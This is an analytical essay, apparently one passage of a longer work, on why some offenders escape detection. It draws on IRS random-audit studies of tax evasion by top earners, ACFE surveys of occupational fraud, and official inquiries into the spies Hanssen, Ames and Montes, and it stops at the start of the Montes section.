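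*Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues, 2025) uses 105,167 random audits by the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) for the tax years 2006 to 2013. The IRS oversampled high earners, and 12,003 of the audits were of people in the top 1% by reported income, which is enough for fairly precise estimates even for the top 0.01%.

Auditors found that people had failed to report 4.0% of their true income overall. The rate was 4% to 5% across most of the income distribution but fell sharply within the top 0.1%, reaching 0.6% in the top 0.01%. These figures include honest mistakes as well as deliberate evasion.

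The richest Americans appeared to be the most honest taxpayers, although they had the most opportunity to cheat. In the bottom 99%, about 90% of income is wages and pensions, which employers and pension funds report to the IRS. In the top 0.01%, about two thirds of income comes from sources such as private businesses and capital gains, about which the IRS receives much less independent information.

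### Evasion that the random audits missed

Most IRS audits target returns that look suspicious rather than random ones. Between 2007 and 2013, these audits covered about 17% of the top 0.01% each year, and the auditors recommended an extra $967 million of tax a year. Even if the other 83% had paid everything they owed, the group would have evaded at least 1.2% of its tax. The estimate from the random audits was below 0.05% for the same group.

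Auditors' recommendations are sometimes wrong, and taxpayers in the top 0.01% dispute around 60% of the extra tax that auditors ask for. Even if they had won every dispute, the minimum would still be about 0.5%, ten times the estimate from the random audits.

Hidden foreign accounts provide more direct evidence. In 2008 the American government began a crackdown in which some foreign banks handed over records and account holders who came forward could avoid criminal prosecution. Tens of thousands of people disclosed accounts. Among them, Guyton and colleagues found 187 whom the IRS had audited at random before they first reported a foreign account. The auditors had noticed a failure to report one in fewer than five of those cases.

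That comparison is a little unfair to the auditors because they did not specifically check for foreign accounts before tax year 2009. They did check 98 people who later joined the government's disclosure programme, and again flagged fewer than five, or at most about 4%.

These samples are small, and they leave out evaders whom the auditors caught, because a person caught in a random audit would have had no secret account left to disclose. Guyton and colleagues therefore made a second comparison that avoids this problem. Nearly 7% of the top 0.01% appear on the lists of people who disclosed accounts, far more than the share of rich taxpayers whom the random audits found with an undeclared account. The lists are also incomplete, since the first-time reporters on them disclosed only about 12% of the wealth that Americans were probably hiding in tax havens in 2007.

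The random audits also missed evasion inside private businesses. Partnerships and S corporations (a type of closely held company) generally pay no corporate income tax. Instead, their profits "pass through" to the owners' personal tax returns, where they make up about 45% of the reported income of the very highest earners. An auditor who checks only the owner's return can see whether the owner copied the company's profit correctly, but not whether the company understated it. According to Equitable Growth's *Tax evasion at the top of the U.S. income distribution*, a summary by three of the researchers, auditors who came across such income also audited the business in less than 5% of cases.

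The IRS had examined some of these companies in a separate programme of 4,515 random audits for tax years 2003 and 2004. These audits found that S corporations had failed to report 19.5% of their net business income, which Guyton and colleagues calculate is about five times what the audits of individuals had found.

The company audits found that large S corporations failed to report about 15% of their income at most levels of owner income, but only about 5% when the owner was in the top 0.1%. Either those companies were more honest, or they were too complicated for the auditors, who followed the same procedures as in routine audits.

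Guyton and colleagues have some evidence for the second explanation. The IRS later required people who had used either of two suspect tax schemes to identify themselves. Participation in each scheme rose steeply with income, even within the top 1%. In one, nearly all the participants with very high incomes were owners of large S corporations, who had looked very compliant in the audits. But these disclosures don't show how much income each participant hid, and not every participant had broken the law.

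### How much the top 1% hide

On the random audits alone, the top 1% accounted for 11.4% of all unreported income. Guyton and colleagues added estimates of offshore and business evasion under low, central and high assumptions. Their central estimate of hidden offshore income in 2007 is

$1,058 billion held in tax havens × 95% hidden × 6% taxable return ≈ $60 billion

For private businesses, the central assumption is that 20% of profits go unreported.

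| | Random audits alone | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1%'s share of all unreported income | 11.4% | 20.7% | 33.0% | 44.2% |
| Top 0.01%'s share of all unreported income | 0.6% | 2.1% | 7.5% | 14.5% |
| Share of the top 1%'s own income that goes unreported | 2.3% | 5.6% | 9.2% | 14.9% |

The corrections therefore add between 9 and 33 percentage points to the top 1%'s share. Much of the difference between the low and central estimates comes from one assumption about who hides business profits. Both start from almost the same rate of unreported profit (19.5% and 20%). The low estimate incorporates the finding that the richest owners under-report less, while the central one is based on the assumption that owners at all income levels under-report at the same rate. So the central estimate depends partly on assuming that auditors did badly at the top, and we can't use it as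 further evidence that they did.

Even on the low assumptions, the top 1% fail to report about as large a share of their income as everyone else. This is strong evidence that they are no more honest than other taxpayers, though the evidence that they are less honest is weaker.

### When concealment is worth paying for

Guyton and colleagues explain the pattern by extending a 1972 model from the economists Allingham and Sandmo. In the original, a taxpayer decides how much income to hide by weighing the tax saved against the risk of a penalty. In the new version, the taxpayer can also pay a fixed fee to lower the chance of being caught. The fee could stand for the cost of an offshore account or a complicated business structure.

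A made-up example shows how this works for a risk-neutral taxpayer, who cares only about the average outcome. Suppose an evader has a 30% chance of being caught, and a caught evader repays the tax plus a penalty of 75%. For $20,000, an adviser can cut the risk to 5%. If *T* is the tax at stake, the average gains from evasion are

without the fee: T − 0.30 × 1.75 × T = 0.475T

with the fee: T − 0.05 × 1.75 × T − 20,000 = 0.9125T − 20,000

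The fee is worth paying when 0.4375T is more than $20,000, so the tax at stake must be above about $45,700. Paying $20,000 would save an average of $4,375 for a person evading $10,000 of tax and $437,500 for a person evading $1 million. At a tax rate of 35%, the break-even point is about $131,000 of hidden income, or a tenth of a $1.3 million income. The richer evader therefore ends up harder to catch without being more skilled or dishonest.

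In this simplified example, evasion pays on average even without the fee, so a risk-neutral taxpayer would hide everything. In the full model, people dislike risk and may hide only part of their income. Guyton and colleagues prove that everyone above some level of income will pay for concealment, provided that the share of income people want to hide does not shrink to zero as they get richer. The condition matters because a billionaire who wanted to evade only $10,000 of tax would have no more reason to pay the fee than anyone else evading that amount.

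The model also allows for people who aren't rich to conceal income. Some methods, such as taking payment in cash, cost very little, and self-employed people at all income levels use them.

It also implies that more auditing can lead to more concealment. If the IRS raised the ordinary risk of detection from 30% to 50%, but its audits still caught only 5% of those who pay the fee, the break-even point would fall from $45,700 to about $25,400, and more evaders would find the fee worthwhile. The IRS may have given the very rich this incentive to conceal, because it audited them often but seldom examined their businesses.

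The model fits the evidence, but so do other explanations. Guyton and colleagues have no data on what anyone paid for concealment or how much it lowered their risk. Some rich people may have escaped detection because auditors did not examine their businesses, which they would have owned anyway. Their advantage would then come from their position rather than any special effort to hide, like a treasurer's advantage over a cashier when both steal from their employer.

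Money also helps after detection. Most of the bottom 90% dispute a far smaller share of the extra tax that auditors recommend than the top 0.01% do, about a quarter or less. This is partly because rich people's affairs more often fall in a grey area between legal avoidance and evasion. An adviser who finds a defensible reading of the law may protect a client even when the auditor sees everything.

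### The dispute over the estimates

Random audits also miss some simple evasion, because some auditors are less thorough than others. *Response to a Comment by Auten and Splinter* (Reck, Risch and Zucman, 2021) reports that the most thorough auditors find about three times as much as the average. The IRS therefore scales up its results to estimate what the most thorough auditors would have found if they had examined everyone. This raises the estimated share of all income that goes unreported from about 4% to nearly 11%. But the method was designed to estimate a national total, and it doesn't show how much of the extra evasion was by the rich.

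The first version of Guyton and colleagues' study, in 2021, multiplied the evasion found in each audit by roughly the same number, regardless of who did the audit. Gerald Auten and David Splinter, two government economists, objected that this had an "inherent upward bias" at the top of the income distribution. They argued that when an audit finds a lot of evasion, the auditor was probably thorough, so the amount found needs little further correction. They did not dispute that random audits missed offshore and business evasion.

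Reck and colleagues replied that the opposite error also happens. In their example, 10% of auditors find all evasion and 90% find a fifth of it. Together they find 28%, so the uniform multiplier is about 3.6. If two taxpayers each hide $100,000, the estimated evasion is $357,000 for the one with the thorough auditor and $71,000 for the one with the typical auditor. The average across all taxpayers is correct, but some people appear much richer than they are and others much poorer. Reck and colleagues argued that nobody could say in advance which error mattered more for the top 1%.

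They did accept, though, that the original method might overstate evasion at the very top. When they tried multipliers that were smaller for people with more detected evasion, as Auten and Splinter had proposed, estimated evasion in the top 1% fell, although they thought those particular multipliers arbitrary. In a later companion paper, Guyton and colleagues wrote that the criticism "rightly identifies an important gap in our understanding", and they have since changed the method. The 2021 version estimated that the top 1% failed to report 21% of their income, according to Tax Observatory's *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution*. The central estimate is now 17%.

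If that estimate is right, the random audits found a little over a tenth of the income that the top 1% failed to report, compared with about a third for taxpayers as a whole. This comparison is the closest measure in the tax data of how much harder the rich are to catch, but it is rough because it relies on disputed assumptions about who is responsible for the evasion that average auditors miss.

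Researchers also disagree about how to decide who is rich. In a reply published in Marginal Revolution's *The Piketty-Saez-Zucman response to Auten and Splinter* (2023), Splinter cited an earlier study in which the top 1% accounted for only 5% of under-reporting. But that study ranked people by reported income, so a millionaire who hid nearly all of it would be counted as poor. In Guyton and colleagues' audits, the top 1% accounted for about 4% of detected under-reporting when people were ranked by reported income, and about 11% when they were ranked by income as corrected by the auditors. The same change in ranking reduced the bottom tenth's share from 21% to 1.4%.

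The two sides still disagree about the top 1%'s share of unreported income. Auten and Splinter (2024), in *Income Inequality in the United States*, argue that people who report business losses account for a significant share of unreported business income, so estimates that assign it only to people with reported profits exaggerate evasion at the top. According to Guyton and colleagues, Auten and Splinter's method gives the top 1% about 18% of all unreported income, while their own range is 22% to 39% once they allow for what average auditors miss. Piketty, Saez and Zucman (2026), in *Income Inequality in the United States*, find a similar gap on a slightly different measure. For 2019 they put Auten and Splinter's figure at 11.4% and their own at 28.3%, even though their method now takes account of reported losses. They think 11.4% is too low because the audits behind it did not examine most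 partnership and S corporation income. Zucman co-wrote both this paper and the study by Guyton and colleagues, so the two papers' agreement is not independent confirmation.

Both Guyton and colleagues and Reck and colleagues stress that random audits missed evasion by the richest taxpayers because of the audit procedures of the time, not because of random selection, which is still the best way to get a representative sample. Generalists examined a billionaire's return in much the same way as a shopkeeper's. The IRS has specialist teams for very rich taxpayers, and random audits by those teams might find much more. One study that Guyton and colleagues cite found that audits of complex partnerships brought in $20 for every dollar spent, compared with $10 for simple ones, so auditors who look for evasion can find it even in complex arrangements.

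### Income that somebody else reports

Evasion differs most between types of income. IRS estimates for tax years 2008 to 2010, which Guyton and colleagues reproduce, show that evasion depends heavily on whether someone other than the taxpayer reports the income.

| Information the IRS receives from others | Examples | Share of income unreported |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial, and the payer also withholds tax | Wages | 1% |
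| Substantial | Interest and dividends | 7% |
| Some | Partnership and S corporation income, capital gains | 19% |
| Little or none | Sole traders' profits, rents | 63% |

If an employee leaves out part of their salary, their tax return won't match the form that the employer has already sent to the IRS. A computer can spot the mismatch, so cleverness is little help. The IRS's *Compliance presence* reports that the agency closed 987,460 cases from its main matching programme in fiscal year 2025, about twice the number of audits.

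Guyton and colleagues cite several studies in which people seldom evaded tax on income that a third party reported. One is *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, a Danish audit experiment by Kleven and colleagues (2011). Low evasion among employees may reflect limited opportunity more than honesty. Differences in opportunity could also explain why better-educated Dutch people were more likely to admit tax fraud.

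Third-party reports work only if the third party is independent. A partnership or S corporation sends the IRS a form showing each owner's share of the profit, but an owner who controls the company also controls what goes on the form. About two thirds of S corporations had a single shareholder in 2017, and in those cases the form is hardly more than a second statement by the same person.

Until 2014, the IRS received no routine reports of interest or dividends that Americans earned in foreign accounts. The Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act, passed in 2010 and put into effect in 2014, requires foreign banks to report accounts that belong to Americans. Researchers using the reports for 2015 to 2018 found about $2 trillion of American wealth in tax havens. In terms of the model, the law raised the risk of detection for people who had already paid for concealment, whereas more audits of the old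 kind would mainly have caught people who had not.

The law didn't end offshore evasion, and a 2022 Senate report linked a gap in the law to "the largest tax evasion case in U.S. history". The law also did nothing about American companies that understate their profits at home, which probably cost more even before the law. Under Guyton and colleagues' central assumptions, taxpayers hid about $130 billion of income through private businesses and about $60 billion through offshore accounts in 2007. Audit rates for partnerships and S corporations then fell by more than 80% between 2011 and 2019, to about 0.05%, which was lower than the rate for people with very low incomes.

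### Audit rates for high incomes today

The IRS still audits the very rich more often than other people. For tax year 2021, the latest for which the normal time limit for audits has passed, it audited 6.6% of people with incomes of at least $10 million, 3.9% of those with $5 million to $10 million and 0.9% of those with $1 million to $5 million.

Those rates will probably fall. Audits of people with incomes above $400,000 rose from about 35,000 to 58,000 in fiscal year 2024 and then dropped in 2025, according to Taxgirl (2026). Examination and collection staff fell from 27,217 to 19,612 during fiscal 2025. The IRS expects to start 2,264 audits of high-income individuals in fiscal 2026, a third of the 6,786 it started the year before (IRS budget request, cited in Bloomberg Government's *IRS CEO Promises Audits of Wealthy as Democrats Slam Worker Cuts* (2026)). A Wall Street Journal article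 quoted in TaxProf Blog's *WSJ* (2026) reports a smaller decline for people with incomes of at least $10 million, whose audits fell by 9% in 2025 and were on course to fall by another 39% in 2026.

The revenue figures are less clear. The money the IRS collected through enforcement fell by 5% in fiscal 2025, but Treasury officials say it rose by 12% in the first five months of fiscal 2026, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows*. Audits can take years, so current revenue partly reflects cases the IRS opened before the staff cuts.

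Fewer audits should make evasion safer and concealment less necessary. Suppose an audit catches every evader who has not paid the $20,000 fee for concealment and none who has. At the 17% audit rate that the top 0.01% faced between 2007 and 2013, the fee is worth paying when more than about $67,000 of tax is at stake. At a 6.6% rate, the threshold is about $173,000, so some rich evaders would stop paying for concealment.

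## Which employees who defraud their employer last longest?

Occupational fraud is fraud that people commit against the organisation they work for. Tax evaders may have to pay to hide their evasion, but an employee's job provides much of what they need to hide a theft. They may have access to the accounts, know which checks the firm runs and even manage the people who run them. The largest collection of cases comes from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body that surveys fraud investigators every two years. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases in 143 countries.

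### How long discovered frauds last

ACFE asked each investigator to describe the largest occupational fraud they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The investigation had to be complete, and the investigator had to be reasonably sure who was responsible. Every fraud in the survey was discovered, so the survey can show how long discovered frauds ran before someone noticed them, but not how likely a fraud is to be discovered.

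Those durations are a poor guide to who escapes. Suppose 100 cashiers and 100 finance directors defraud their employers. The employers discover all the cashiers, after a median of eight months, but only 20 of the directors, after a median of six. A survey of discovered frauds would make the directors look slightly easier to catch, although 80 of them got away.

Asking investigators for their largest case also biases the results towards long frauds, because losses grow with time. Most of them had handled more than five cases in two years, and 29% had handled more than 20, so the survey leaves out many smaller frauds.

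The median fraud lasted 12 months and cost $104,000. A third ended within six months, and 5% lasted more than five years. The last column of the table gives the shares we would expect if every fraud had the same risk of discovery each month.

| Time until discovery | Median loss | Share of cases | Share expected with equal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 months | $40,000 | 33% | 29% |
| 7–12 months | $100,000 | 23% | 21% |
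| 13–24 months | $150,000–$168,000 | 22% | 25% |
| 25–36 months | $250,000 | 9% | 13% |
| 37–60 months | $429,000–$800,000 | 8% | 9% |
| Over 60 months | $1,115,000 | 5% | 3% |

With equal risk and a median of 12 months, the share of frauds that last longer than *t* months is

share = 2^(−t/12)

If every fraud had the same 50% chance of being caught each year, 1 in 32, or about 3%, would last five years. The real figure is only a little higher, so frauds that last five years may do so more through luck than skill. The spread of durations is therefore weak evidence that some fraudsters hide better than others. Consistent differences between groups of employees are better evidence.

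### Seniority

| Position | Share of cases | Median loss | Median duration | Loss per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary employee | 41% | $50,000 | 8 months | $6,300 |
| Manager | 41% | $125,000 | 14 months | $8,900 |
| Owner or executive | 16% | $475,000 | 23 months | $20,700 |

Owners and executives cost their organisations 9.5 times as much as ordinary employees did. That ratio combines longer frauds with faster theft:

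475,000 / 50,000 = (23 / 8) × (20,700 / 6,300) ≈ 2.9 × 3.3

So late discovery accounts for a little less than half of the difference (on a logarithmic scale), and taking more each month accounts for the rest. The split is rough because ACFE calculates the monthly loss by dividing one median by another.

The difference in duration is unlikely to be a fluke, since it appears in three ACFE reports. The median fraud by an owner or executive lasted 24 months in *Fraud at the Top* (2018), 18 in *Report to the Nations 2022* (2022) and 24 in *Occupational Fraud 2024* (2024). The median fraud by an ordinary employee lasted 12, 8 and 8 months. But the reports could share the same bias, since they all rely on cases that investigators completed and chose to report.

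The types of fraud that executives' jobs let them commit seem to explain only a small part of why they last longer. Some types do take much longer to discover than others, with a median of 24 months for false financial statements and 9 months for theft of cash on hand. The 2026 survey also lists the types of fraud committed in each department. If every type took its usual time to discover, the mix of frauds in executive and upper management would give an average of about 14 months, and the mix in customer service about 12. That 2-month difference is far smaller than the 15-month difference between executives and ordinary employees. This check is rough because the categories are broad, and a director's billing fraud may be very different from a clerk's.

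ACFE suggests that senior people have more access, may have more technical ability, and can override checks or intimidate subordinates who might report them. But in the 2026 survey, investigators named an override of existing checks as the main weakness in about a fifth of cases at every level of seniority. Executives may still override checks more often, because investigators could name only one main weakness per case.

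The evidence for intimidation is somewhat better. In the 2022 edition, bullying was much more common among owners and executives than among other fraudsters. In the 2026 edition, it was one of four behaviours associated with the longest frauds, which had median durations of 18 to 24 months. But bullying may be a sign of seniority rather than a cause of late discovery.

How long senior people last also varies with the employer. In the 2024 edition, the median fraud by an executive lasted 18 months where the organisation trained its managers to recognise fraud, and 32 months where it didn't. For middle managers the figures were 13 and 20 months. The median for executives in organisations with training was therefore slightly shorter than the median for middle managers in organisations without it. Training may not explain the whole difference, because organisations that offer it probably have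 better checks in general.

Seniority continues to help offenders after they are discovered. In the 2026 survey, employers dismissed 75% of ordinary employees who had committed fraud but only 52% of owners and executives. They imposed no punishment on 2% of the ordinary employees and 12% of the owners and executives. Some of this difference is unsurprising, since an owner is hard to dismiss.

### Accomplices, long service and education

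People who work together steal more, but they don't last longer. The median loss was $55,000 for people acting alone, $125,000 for pairs and $324,000 for groups of three or more. The median duration was 12 months for all three, so the nearly sixfold difference in losses comes from faster theft. If a pair splits $125,000 evenly, each person gets $62,500, only slightly more than the median for someone acting alone.

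ACFE thinks accomplices help people get around checks, many of which depend on two employees doing separate parts of a task. But any accomplice might also confide in a colleague, and tips are the main way employers discover fraud. These effects could cancel out. Accomplices may also be linked to larger losses partly because investigators look harder when a loss is large and so find more of the people involved.

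Losses also rise with length of service, from a median of $50,000 for people in their first year to $200,000 for those with more than ten years. The 2026 edition doesn't give durations by length of service, but in the 2022 edition, frauds by people with more than ten years' service lasted a median of 24 months, compared with 10 months for people with five years or less. ACFE concluded that fraud is a skill and that people get better at it the longer they work for a company.

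Part of the difference in duration could come from how service was counted. Someone who joined a firm two years ago can't have been defrauding it for three, so if investigators counted service up to the date of discovery, long frauds could only appear among long-serving staff. Promotion doesn't fully explain the larger losses, because even among ordinary employees, long-serving fraudsters cost their employers $127,000 and newer ones $36,000. But the 2022 edition doesn't compare durations within each level of seniority.

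Better-educated fraudsters also cause larger losses. The median loss was $55,000 for people with a high school education or less, $145,000 for those with a university degree and $234,000 for those with a postgraduate degree. The 2026 survey doesn't break down cases by both education and position, so it can't show whether education matters among people in similar positions. It also doesn't report how long the frauds lasted by education level.

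*Thieves from within* (Peltier‐Rivest and Lanoue, 2012) examined offenders' education and the losses they caused, using an ACFE survey of Canadian cases from 2006. Education was related to losses on its own, but in an analysis that also included position, gender and the presence of accomplices, only position and accomplices remained statistically significant. Education may still have an effect that the survey was too small to detect. It could also matter indirectly, since a degree helps people get the senior jobs from which they can steal more.

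### Access without technical skill

A smaller study, *Insider Threat Study* (Cummings, Lewellen and colleagues, 2012), gives more detail about the jobs that fraudsters held. The researchers, who worked at CERT, a computer security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, used Secret Service files to examine 80 frauds, mostly in American financial services. Insiders, people who abuse access that an organisation has given them, committed 67 of the frauds, and outsiders committed the rest. All but one of the insider cases ended in a finding of guilt.

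In the 47 insider cases with full dates, the fraud ran for an average of 32 months before discovery. Employers then took almost five more months to contact law enforcement. A few very long frauds can raise an average like this one much more than a median like ACFE's 12 months. The average in the ACFE survey would be about 18 months if frauds in the longest group lasted seven years.

The 32 months may also be too high for the insiders as a group. Managers averaged 33 months and non-managers 18, and there were about equal numbers of each, which suggests an overall average of about 25. Elsewhere in the study, 61 cases with known durations, including some by outsiders, also averaged about 25 months. Even 25 months is longer than the ACFE average, perhaps because employers and prosecutors are more likely to pursue serious cases.

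| Job | Number of insiders | Average time until discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting staff | 6 | 41 months |
| Managers and supervisors | 31 | 33 months |
| Technical staff | 4 | 26 months |
| Analysts | 3 | 20 months |
| Customer service staff | 14 | 10 months |

The accounting staff lasted longer than the managers, although they were not supervisors. There were only six of them, so one or two long cases could account for the difference. Still, Cummings and colleagues plausibly argue that accounting staff lasted longer because they were often both the first and the last people to check the books. One accountant had sole charge of the accounts for her supervisor's other business and stole more than $100,000 from it over six years. The supervisor noticed only when preparing to buy a house. Customer service staff, whose work is easier to audit, lasted a quarter as long as the accounting staff.

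Few of the offenders needed technical skill, even though the study included only cases that involved some use of information technology and excluded simple thefts from cash drawers. In 57 of the 80 cases (71%), offenders used access they had been given for their work or got around a procedure by non-technical means. Only six offenders held technical jobs, and four of them used no technical methods.

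Technical skill may still help, because the study would not include insiders who used it to escape discovery. Planning does seem to help in a different setting, financial misreporting by companies. *Information Production, Misconduct Effort, and the Duration of Financial Misrepresentation* found that this misconduct lasted longer when it was well planned or more complex.

Cummings and colleagues also cast some doubt on the idea that long-serving fraudsters last longer because they have had more practice. On average, insiders had worked for their employer for more than five years before the first known theft. If that was in fact their first theft, they had by then built up trust and knowledge of the organisation, but no experience of stealing from it.

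Managers seldom needed willing accomplices. Only 13 of the 67 insider cases involved collusion, and only one of those involved a manager or supervisor. When managers involved their staff, the staff mostly didn't know they were helping with a fraud. Authority over other people may therefore provide some of the same help as an accomplice, without anyone else knowing about the fraud.

### Warning signs

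Only 4% of the fraudsters in the 2026 ACFE survey had a previous conviction for fraud, and 88% of the background checks that employers ran before hiring them found nothing of concern. Some may still have been experienced offenders without a record, because employers never referred 46% of the cases in the survey to law enforcement.

Their behaviour was more revealing, at least in hindsight. Investigators reported at least one of 20 warning signs in 84% of cases, and two or more in over half. The most common were living beyond their means (39%), financial difficulties (29%) and an unusually close relationship with a supplier or customer (17%).

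Fraudsters who showed these signs caused a median loss of $125,000, compared with $94,000 for those who showed none. If the signs led to early discovery, their losses should have been smaller. A large theft may produce the signs, since it gives the thief more to spend. Investigators also described the behaviour after they knew who was guilty, when an expensive car or a bad temper is easy to reinterpret as a warning.

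The survey has no comparison group of honest employees, and many honest employees also have money troubles or get on well with a supplier. Suppose 10 people in a workforce of 1,000 are committing fraud, and 84% of the fraudsters and 30% of the honest employees show a warning sign. About 8 fraudsters and 297 honest people would show one. An employer that investigated them all would investigate about 35 honest people for every fraudster.

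## Did long-serving spies escape through skill or through weak checks?

Employees who steal from a firm often know which checks it runs. A spy who works in counterintelligence, the branch of government that looks for foreign spies, knows the checks even better and may run some of them. If knowing an overseer's methods helps offenders escape detection anywhere, it should help them in counterintelligence.

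Official inquiries describe in unusual detail how three Americans spied for years from inside their own agencies: Robert Hanssen of the FBI, Aldrich Ames of the CIA and Ana Montes of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies the Pentagon with intelligence. These cases were investigated because the three had done so much harm over so many years, so they can't be used to estimate how long most spies last. But the inquiries do show what colleagues noticed at the time and what happened when those colleagues spoke up.

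### Robert Hanssen's three careers

Hanssen joined the FBI in 1976 and worked mainly on Soviet counterintelligence. He first sold secrets to the GRU, Soviet military intelligence, in November 1979, according to *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Deterring, Detecting, and Investigating* (2003) by the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General. The FBI arrested him in February 2001, two months before he had to retire. He had betrayed dozens of human sources, and the Soviets executed at least three of them.

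He spied for a little over nine of the 21 years. He stopped in the spring of 1981, after his wife found him with a message from the GRU. He then worked for the KGB, the main Soviet intelligence service, from October 1985 to December 1991, and started spying again in July 1999.

The inspectors rejected the idea that Hanssen was a "master spy" and blamed longstanding faults in the FBI's security.

| Check | What happened in Hanssen's case |
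|---|---|
| Polygraph (lie detector) | The FBI never asked him to take one |
| Financial disclosure | The FBI never asked him to fill in a form |
| Background reinvestigation | He had one in 25 years, and nobody resolved the warning signs it raised |
| Control of documents | He walked out with numbered Top Secret originals |
| Computer audits | The system could track his searches, but the FBI reviewed them only after an allegation |
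| Supervision | Nobody evaluated his work during his six years on loan to the State Department |
| Records of misconduct | His many security breaches never reached his security file |

He also took great risks. He used an FBI telephone line to communicate with the KGB, and put much of the cash it paid him into a savings account in his own name at a bank a block from FBI headquarters. He suggested that the KGB try to recruit his best friend. In 1993 he approached a GRU officer in a garage and said he was an FBI agent who had spied before. The officer turned him away, Russia protested to the American government, and the FBI investigated but failed to identify the man.

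In 1990 Hanssen's brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, told a supervisor that Hanssen's wife had found $5,000 in unexplained cash, but the supervisor dismissed the matter. The two men remember the conversation differently, but the inspectors concluded that the supervisor had heard enough to justify following up. On another occasion Hanssen broke into his colleagues' computer files, grew nervous, and reported the break-in himself, calling it a demonstration of poor security, and nobody questioned him about it.

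### Knowing what nobody would check

Some of Hanssen's conduct was less reckless than it looks. During his last period of spying, he repeatedly searched the FBI's computer system for his own name and address to check whether he was under investigation. The searches would have been hard to explain to an auditor, but they carried little risk if he knew that nobody read the logs. The inspectors accept that he used his knowledge of the FBI's methods and its poor security. He later told investigators that he "would never have done it" if he had thought the risk of detection was very great. A convicted spy has some reason to blame his employer's security, but Hanssen's behaviour fits the claim.

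His knowledge also helped with timing. He broke off contact in December 1991, when the Soviet Union was collapsing and he knew that the FBI and CIA were starting a new hunt for spies in their ranks. He said he stopped out of guilt, but the inspectors were sceptical. The FBI then put far more people onto espionage cases and caught several Russian spies, including Ames. Hanssen was inactive for most of this period, apart from the failed approach in 1993, which he followed on the FBI's own computers.

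In 1999 Hanssen found through the same computer system that the FBI was looking for a spy, not knowing it was him, and that the investigators suspected a CIA officer. He went back to the KGB, although a cautious man less than two years from retirement would have done nothing. He did so partly because he was in debt and partly, he said, to save the CIA officer by warning the KGB about the investigation.

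His advantage over the people looking for him came mostly from access. He had a talent for computers that was unusual in the FBI at the time, but he didn't need it to search for his own name.

### How the FBI came to pursue the wrong man

In 1985 and 1986 the CIA and FBI lost nearly all their important human sources against the Soviet Union. The FBI set up a six-person task force to find out how the Soviets had identified two of them. The FBI's document controls were so poor that the task force could not determine who had access to the two cases, so it did not investigate any FBI employees. In 1987 it reported that there was no evidence of a Soviet spy in the FBI, but it had not explained the losses.

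After Ames's arrest in 1994, the FBI looked for another spy who was reportedly even more damaging. It decided early that the spy worked for the CIA and settled on one officer there. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General thought this first choice understandable. A long investigation produced no conclusive evidence against the officer, but the FBI squad grew more convinced of his guilt. His behaviour was sometimes ambiguous, and the squad believed it had picked him by an objective and scientific process. Several senior managers had serious doubts, but the FBI sent the Justice Department a 70-page report that described him as a spy and did not mention those doubts. The FBI never opened even a preliminary inquiry into one of its own employees during the search, though it had information suggesting that the spy might be one.

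A belief that the spy is brilliant makes this kind of mistake harder to correct, because a search that finds nothing then does little to clear an innocent suspect. Suppose an investigator thinks a suspect is 50% likely to be guilty, and a thorough search would find proof against 80% of guilty people and no innocent ones. If the search finds nothing, the probability of guilt should fall to 17%. If the investigator thinks the spy is so skilled that the search would have only a 20% chance of finding proof against him, the probability falls only to 44%.

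The officer was not prosecuted, because in late 2000, while prosecutors were still reviewing his case, the FBI received information that identified Hanssen. The FBI later exonerated the officer.

### Aldrich Ames and the money

Ames ran the CIA branch that checked whether the agency's Soviet operations were secure. In April 1985 he offered secrets to the KGB to pay his debts, and he spied until his arrest in February 1994. He may have received about $2.5 million, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case and Its Implications* (1994).

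Aldrich Ames hid his KGB money badly. Between April 1985 and November 1993 he spent at least $1.4 million, more than four times his take-home pay. He paid $540,000 in cash for a house and bought two Jaguars. One supervisor recalled that he was drunk about three times a week during his posting to Rome. He missed one meeting with the KGB because he went to Zurich instead of Vienna. In 1993, while the FBI was investigating him, he let his boss play games on a laptop that held classified files and a folder named after his KGB contact.

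Colleagues noticed much of this behavior. In Rome, a subordinate searched the office database and concluded that Ames was not reporting all his meetings with a Soviet official, but did not tell any senior manager. During a background investigation in 1991, one co-worker said they would not be surprised if Ames were a spy, then retracted the remark. The security officer who reviewed the results saw no counterintelligence concern.

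Ames did have some good cover. His job gave him a legitimate reason to meet Soviet officials, and he told people that his wife came from a rich Colombian family. A CIA officer sent to Bogotá in 1991 reported, on thin evidence, that the family was prominent and financially stable. The story would also have seemed plausible because the CIA had investigated another employee for spending too much in 1988, and that employee proved the money was a spouse's inheritance.

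Ames also had expert help from the KGB, which spread false explanations for the lost sources. In 1988 one of its officers told the CIA that five of them had been lost through careless work, and CIA staff spent much of the next two years assessing that claim. But the KGB had itself created the need for this deception by arresting so many of Ames's victims so quickly, and its officers told him they regretted it. Ames was also lucky that Edward Lee Howard, a former CIA employee, had betrayed some of the same operations. The CIA suspected Howard first, until it realised that he had known nothing about several of the others.

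The useful tip came in November 1989 from an employee who knew that Ames had had little money before his posting to Rome and that his wife's family was not rich. A single investigator took up the case, and by January 1990 he had found no record of a mortgage on the house and had details of three large cash or currency transactions. He then left for a two-month training course, nobody took over the case while he was away, and his superiors gave him other work when he returned. CIA security officials later said they had not known they had the legal power to request records from other banks.

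In the spring of 1992 a joint CIA and FBI team decided to get Ames's bank records. Many of the deposits matched the dates of his meetings with his Soviet contact, and by October the team was fairly sure he was the spy. Obtaining and analysing the records took months, but nobody had asked for them for more than two years after the tip. As with Bernard Madoff's fraud, the overseer could have made the decisive check all along.

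### Ana Montes, the careful spy

Montes agreed to work for Cuban intelligence in December 1984, when she was a paralegal at the Justice Department. She joined the DIA as an analyst in September 1985 and became its leading expert on Cuba. The FBI arrested her at the agency in September 2001. The Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005) describes a much more disciplined offender than Hanssen or Ames. Her supervisors admired her, and she received one of the highest awards the head of American intelligence could give.

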